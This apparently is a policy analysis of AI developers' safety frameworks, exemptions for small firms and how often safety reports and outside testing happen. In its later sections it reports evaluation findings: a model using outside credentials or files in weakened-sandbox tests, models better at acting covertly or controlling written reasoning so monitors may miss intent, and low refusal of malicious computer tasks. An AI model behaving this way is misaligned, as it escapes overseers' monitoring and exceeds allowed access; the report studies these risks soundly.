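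Some of the missing commitments would have required few staff. Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks, the same as Cohere, and Google DeepMind scored lower than Naver for governance. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Microsoft and Google surely have the staff to write down who has the final say over a risky release, so their low scores probably reflect priorities more than a lack of resources.

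Even Cohere's low score partly reflects its choice of which risks to cover, not just its size. Its framework excluded nuclear risks and the risk of a model acting autonomously because Cohere considered research on their likelihood too immature. Stelling and colleagues would have preferred broader coverage, but more staff would not necessarily have changed Cohere's decision.

Twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences, and the scores measure written commitments, not actual safety work. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results. G42's third place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The assessment of Anthropic's policy is also out of date because the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

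The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose 33 indicators in six areas cover research and model cards as well as frameworks, rates Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They left out model cards and research papers partly because large developers publish more of them, which could bias the results in those companies' favour. It makes sense to count those documents when measuring how much a company discloses, but the framework should carry more weight when assessing what the company has promised to do.

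Smaller developers and those that release open models vary widely as well. Mistral AI, a French company known for its open models, and Zhipu AI were among six developers that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but had not published one by the time of the study. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework. Cohere had published one, so outsiders could see and criticize its reasons for leaving out certain risks.

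Mistral and Cohere have signed the EU Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meta are not on the list, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Size doesn't explain this pattern, since Meta and Xiaomi are large companies and several signatories are small.

However, a signature is weak evidence of public disclosure. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter. Even if Mistral has one, the public might see little of what the company sends the AI Office.

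### Duties that arrive by contract

A company that the law exempts may still have to produce safety records because its suppliers or customers require them. The Code encourages this in some cases. Samwald and colleagues wrote that developers should cooperate with companies that license, modify or build on their models, possibly through agreements to share information about systemic risks.

Suppose the fine-tuning firm replaces its open model with one licensed from the large laboratory. The laboratory has to report some serious incidents to the EU within two days, so it might require the firm to report any problem to the laboratory within 24 hours. A hospital might also ask the firm for its test results, a description of its safeguards and a promise to update both. The firm would be writing a small safety report for each customer, even though no AI safety law required one.

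If the firm had ten such customers and spent 20 hours a year on each, the work would take 200 hours, or 0.5% of its staff's time. That is twice the large laboratory's share in the earlier example. The firm could save time by giving every customer the same document, but a hospital and a drug company may want different tests.

A contract can also create legal risks that the state laws do not. New York's act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but a hospital could sue the fine-tuning firm for breach of contract if the firm broke a promise about testing. A small firm may have little power to negotiate such a promise, especially if one customer provides most of its income.

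Large developers also have to give customers some of this information by law. The European Commission requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build products on them, with an exemption for some open-source models. Good documentation would save the fine-tuning firm from repeating basic tests, but the firm would get less help from an exempt open-source developer that published only the weights and a short description.

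### Should exemptions depend on size or capability?

One argument for exempting small developers is that reporting rules could weaken competition. If the same steps take a tenth of a small company's time but a thousandth of a large company's, the rule favours the large company. If small developers gave up or sold themselves to larger rivals, customers would have fewer choices, and fewer companies would control the most advanced models. Many small firms also build on models that are already available, so a detailed report on each product might add little to what the public knows about catastrophic risk.

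Fixed thresholds also have a practical advantage. A company can estimate its computing power and revenue before it starts training, but it can't know exactly what a model will be able to do. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this.

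The case for tying duties to capability is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. If the start-up's model can help someone make a weapon, the company's revenue of only $60 million doesn't reduce the danger. The California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also warned that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require new legislation.

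Computing power is also an imperfect proxy for capability. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions fine-tune open models on fairly small data sets and quickly make material changes to what the models could do. Such fine-tuning could fall far below the EU's one-third limit. Distillation creates a similar gap, because a developer can transfer some of a powerful model's abilities to another model without repeating the original training.

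Someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and if every small firm had to run a full set of biology and cybersecurity tests to prove that it was exempt, the exemption would save it very little. The EU Code suggests a way to reduce this cost. Its signatories run simpler tests at set points in a model's development and investigate further if the results are worrying. The Code also encourages companies to share testing methods and equipment. The fine-tuning firm could run a cheap shared test after each major change and write a report only if the model did unexpectedly well.

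Both arguments support light duties for the fine-tuning firm, unless its changes make the model much more dangerous. The case for exempting the start-up is much weaker. The state laws could reasonably spare it the quarterly filings but require it to publish a short account of its risk assessment. They would also need to specify a minimum set of tests, because a start-up required to publish only existing results could avoid an embarrassing one by not running the test.

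## Can safety reporting keep pace with fast model releases?

A company that releases one model a year can spend months on its safety report. Anthropic made at least eight releases between 9 June and 9 November 2026, or one about every 22 days. At that pace, staff who write a new report for each release have to start the next one almost as soon as they finish the last. They can save time by reusing earlier work, or the company can report on a schedule separate from its releases.

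### Five months of reports

At least six of the eight releases came with a full system card. The table lists those cards and the Risk Report that Anthropic published during the same period.

| Date in 2026 | Report | Length or relation to other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 pages |
| 30 June | System card for Sonnet 5 | Covers a model that did not advance Anthropic's frontier |
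| July | System card for Opus 5 | Compares the model with Opus 4.8 |
| 14 August | Risk Report | 186 pages |
| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | At least 210 pages; updates the August Risk Report |
| 22 September | System card for Opus 5.5 | Relies on the August Risk Report for its view of alignment risk |
| 9 November | System card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Presents its alignment case as changes to an earlier one |

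The other two releases were Claude Sonnet 5.5, in late September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* noted that Haiku was the third Claude 5.5 model in a month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called Opus 5.5 the company's first release since it had argued for "pacing the frontier". Anthropic released the next two within 15 days, so a company that wants capabilities to grow more slowly may still have just as many reports to write.

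The June card, the August Risk Report and the 1 September card total more than 700 pages in twelve weeks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review of the 319-page June card, has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card". The reviewer skipped much of what had changed little since the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Skipping is sensible at that length, but readers who do it may miss a new caveat in a familiar section.

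Repeating the same subjects in the same order also makes cards easier to compare. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not how safe the models are.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In 2025 three large developers released important models before publishing safety reports for them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Calling the release experimental delayed the report, but people outside Google were already using the model and were exposed to any risk it posed.

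OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A month later it published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August, 42 days later.

All three companies published cards alongside later models. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August 2025, and that November Google published one with Gemini 3 Pro and xAI published one with Grok 4.1.

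OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since a model weaker than one already analysed should add little catastrophic risk. But Sonnet 5 shows why a company might still report on such a model. Anthropic judged that the model did not advance the company's frontier and that its alignment risk was very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Without a card, a customer upgrading from Sonnet 4.6 would have had no warning of the increase.

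### What a deadline does to a report

If a card has to appear on release day, its drafters get only the time left after training and testing, so any delay in testing gives them less time to check the text. Outsiders can't tell whether haste caused the June card's mistake about a grading change, but a drafter with another week might have caught it.

Frequent releases also leave little time to replace a test that has stopped being useful. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for it to measure further progress. The test also used simulated people as targets.

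Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on its influence campaign test. Readers could compare the two models but still couldn't tell whether either could manipulate real people. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its three-month testing cycle in 2024.

A fast release cycle can also make the results of new tests public sooner. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A company that reported once a year might not have published those results for months.

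Developers can also meet a deadline by testing a model before it is finished. Anthropic used the final versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for its own tests unless the card stated otherwise. It gave outside evaluators various versions, some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outside evaluators need time to set up their tests, so they are more likely to test an early version.

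### How long do outside testers get?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access periods for outside evaluators ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. The examples it names are all at the short end, with evaluators given a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

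Testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using existing prompts and public benchmarks. They usually can't design a new test, build the software a model needs to attempt a long task, or repeat a run that failed. With more time, they can adapt their tests to the model and run them often enough to estimate the uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of testers. A larger team could do some of this work faster, but it would still have to build and debug a test before running it.

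With longer testing windows, developers must assign staff to support the testers and may have to delay the release. A window of 20 business days (28 calendar days) for Opus 5.5 would have opened on 25 August, a week before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. METR tested both models, so it would probably have had to work on two at once.

The model may also change during a long testing window. The developer can hold back its latest improvements until the testers finish, or release a model that differs from the one they tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. thezvi thought METR could run only a few tests on the early version and was relying on nearly anecdotal evidence.

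A developer can partly make up for a short testing period by giving testers deeper access. For example, it could show them the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Testers could then see directly that the model gives the right answer a 30% chance, instead of asking the same question a hundred times to estimate it. But technical documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them. Some problems, such as hidden backdoors, are also very hard to find without looking inside the model, even with detailed documents.

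Charnock and colleagues suggest matching testers' access to the size of the change. Basic access might be enough for a minor update, while a sudden leap in capability would justify letting testers examine the model's internal workings. A company that releases a model every few weeks could set testing time the same way, allowing the most time for models that differ most from their predecessors.

### Should the report wait until after the release?

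Some of these problems come from making the report a condition of release. Launching a model is already complicated, and a company in a hurry will press its staff to finish anything that could delay the launch. The staff may meet the deadline by doing the work badly. The rush also wastes safety researchers' time, because they have to drop other work for a task they could have spread over several months.

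The danger can also begin before release. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months, and thieves could already have stolen it. A rule that applies only from release could encourage people to assume that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company. It also sets no reporting date for a model that the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2. This gap matters most when a company's internal models are far more capable than anything it sells, perhaps by more than a year of progress.

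A developer could instead publish a report every quarter, or within about a month of each release. Either schedule could include a duty to report on an unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the developer's public ones and has been used internally for longer than a set period. To limit the cost, the duty could apply only above a set capability level. The developer could also have a few months to publish, so that it would not have to reveal its next product. California's quarterly summaries already cover internal use, but they are confidential.

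The drawback is that people may be exposed to a model before anyone outside the company has seen the case for its safety. That is easier to accept if the previous model is good evidence about the new one. For this to work, progress has to be fairly gradual, and safeguards should be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training over the next several months, ideally six.

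Recent progress makes such a margin harder to maintain. In the Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic reported that a lasting change in the rate of progress now explained its models' general capability scores better than a one-time jump did. If models improve more in the next six months than in the last six, a margin based on past progress will be too small. The company would then need stronger safeguards or more frequent reports.

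Requiring a report before internal use would end the period when a model is in use without one, but it would make the rush to finish reports worse. Companies would also resist publishing details of products they had not announced. Strict rules at release could give a company a reason to keep its best model in-house, where fewer people would know about it.

### Three rules on one calendar

Suppose the invented developer releases a model every six weeks, starting on the first day of a 52-week year, for a total of nine releases. Under the quarterly rule, it publishes a report every 91 days, counting from one published just before the first release. The last row of the table adds a cut-off 30 days before publication, the longest gap Anthropic allows for its Risk Reports.

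| Rule | Reports needed | Average wait for a report on a new model | Longest wait | Days when the newest model had no report, out of 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 9 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 |
| 30 days after release | 9 | 30 days | 30 days | 268 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 44 days | 91 days | 280 |
| Quarterly, with a 30-day cut-off | 4 | 85 days | 119 days | 364 |

The cut-off nearly doubles the average wait. Without it, a model released on day 84 would appear in the quarterly report on day 91. The cut-off limits that report to models released by day 61, so the new model would not appear until the report on day 182. In this calendar, the developer always releases a model during the last month before a report, so no report ever covers its newest model. Actual waits could be shorter because Anthropic allows its drafters to include information from after the cut-off.

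The quarterly rule requires fewer than half as many reports as the other rules. But each report would cover two or three models, so it would probably take more hours than a single system card.

The quarterly rule looks better if the wait for a report is counted from the day staff begin using a model. If they begin eight weeks before release, a report on release day would come after 56 days of use, and one due 30 days after release would come after 86. If the quarterly report also covered internal models, the average wait would be about 50 days, and five of the nine models would appear in a report before release. A 30-day cut-off would raise that average to about 80 days, which is longer than the 56 days for a release-day report.

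### Anthropic's mixed schedule

Anthropic writes system cards and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. It also writes separate analyses of models that are significantly more capable or, if still internal, significantly riskier.

The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. Anthropic had made five releases between the August edition and 9 November, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The separate analyses are meant to cover any model that changes the company's view of the risk between reports. This saves staff from writing a full risk assessment for every small model and lets the public learn about an important one without waiting six months.

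The arrangement depends heavily on Anthropic's judgment. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and the 30-day deadline for analysing an internal model runs from the day Anthropic decides that the model poses greater risks, not the day staff begin using it. If Anthropic took 50 days to decide, it could publish its analysis on day 80 and still comply. The internal rule also covers only misalignment and automated research, so an unreleased model that was more dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not trigger it.

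In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to start using the in-scope internal models it introduced between reports, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. By then, staff may have been using a model for months.

### When can one analysis cover several models?

Anthropic allows its own drafters to group similar models. It also suggests, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers wouldn't need a new one for every release.

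Fable and Mythos are the easiest case because each pair shares an underlying model. One set of tests can measure that model's knowledge, and the card can describe the two sets of safeguards separately.

An analysis of one model's dangerous knowledge may be safer to reuse for another model than an analysis of its behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of chemical and biological risk. Opus 5.5 also shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons, so much of the earlier argument still applied. But Anthropic could not have learned from the biology results that Opus 5.5 would refuse malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated in tests of computer tasks, which were run without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products.

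Behaviour can also change a great deal between versions. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security. Reusing the Mythos 5 result for Mythos 5.2 would have overstated the behaviour more than twelvefold. In another case, relying on an old result could just as easily lead Anthropic to miss a new danger.

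A model's place in the product range is a poor reason for reusing an earlier analysis, because even a small, cheap model can need new scrutiny. Haiku 5.5, for example, was the first in Anthropic's Haiku line of such models to have built-in safeguards against certain high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to CNA.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed in its alignment argument, which has eight main claims. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was better at acting covertly and that its greater abilities weakened two other claims. The company thought the remaining evidence was still more than enough, and it left the other five claims unchanged.

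thezvi liked this format and thought that frequent releases made it almost unavoidable. He worried, though, that Anthropic could dismiss each small change and keep using an argument after it had stopped being credible.

A simple rule for reuse can produce the same problem. Suppose a developer fully analyses a model that scores 50% on its main test for dangerous abilities. Its rule lets it reuse that analysis for any model that scores within five percentage points of the one before. Its next five models score 54%, 58%, 62%, 66% and 70%. Each qualifies for reuse, but the last is 20 points above the only model the developer has fully analysed. If the developer instead compared every model with the original, the 58% model would trigger a new analysis.

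Anthropic's rule for separate analyses could allow a similar drift. The company compares each new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards. Each card can therefore raise the level that the next model must significantly exceed to trigger a separate analysis.

A developer may need a new analysis even if test scores haven't risen. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters came from a setting on its contractor platforms, not from a change in the models. A safety argument can also fail because a model gets better at avoiding the safeguard the argument relies on. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If an earlier analysis assumed that monitors would notice bad intentions in a model's reasoning, staff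 should test that assumption again before reusing it.

A developer can limit these problems by giving each full analysis an expiry date and naming in advance the results that would make it expire sooner. Anthropic's six-month limit on Risk Reports works as an expiry date, but at its release pace in summer and autumn 2026, the company could make about eight releases before a report expires.
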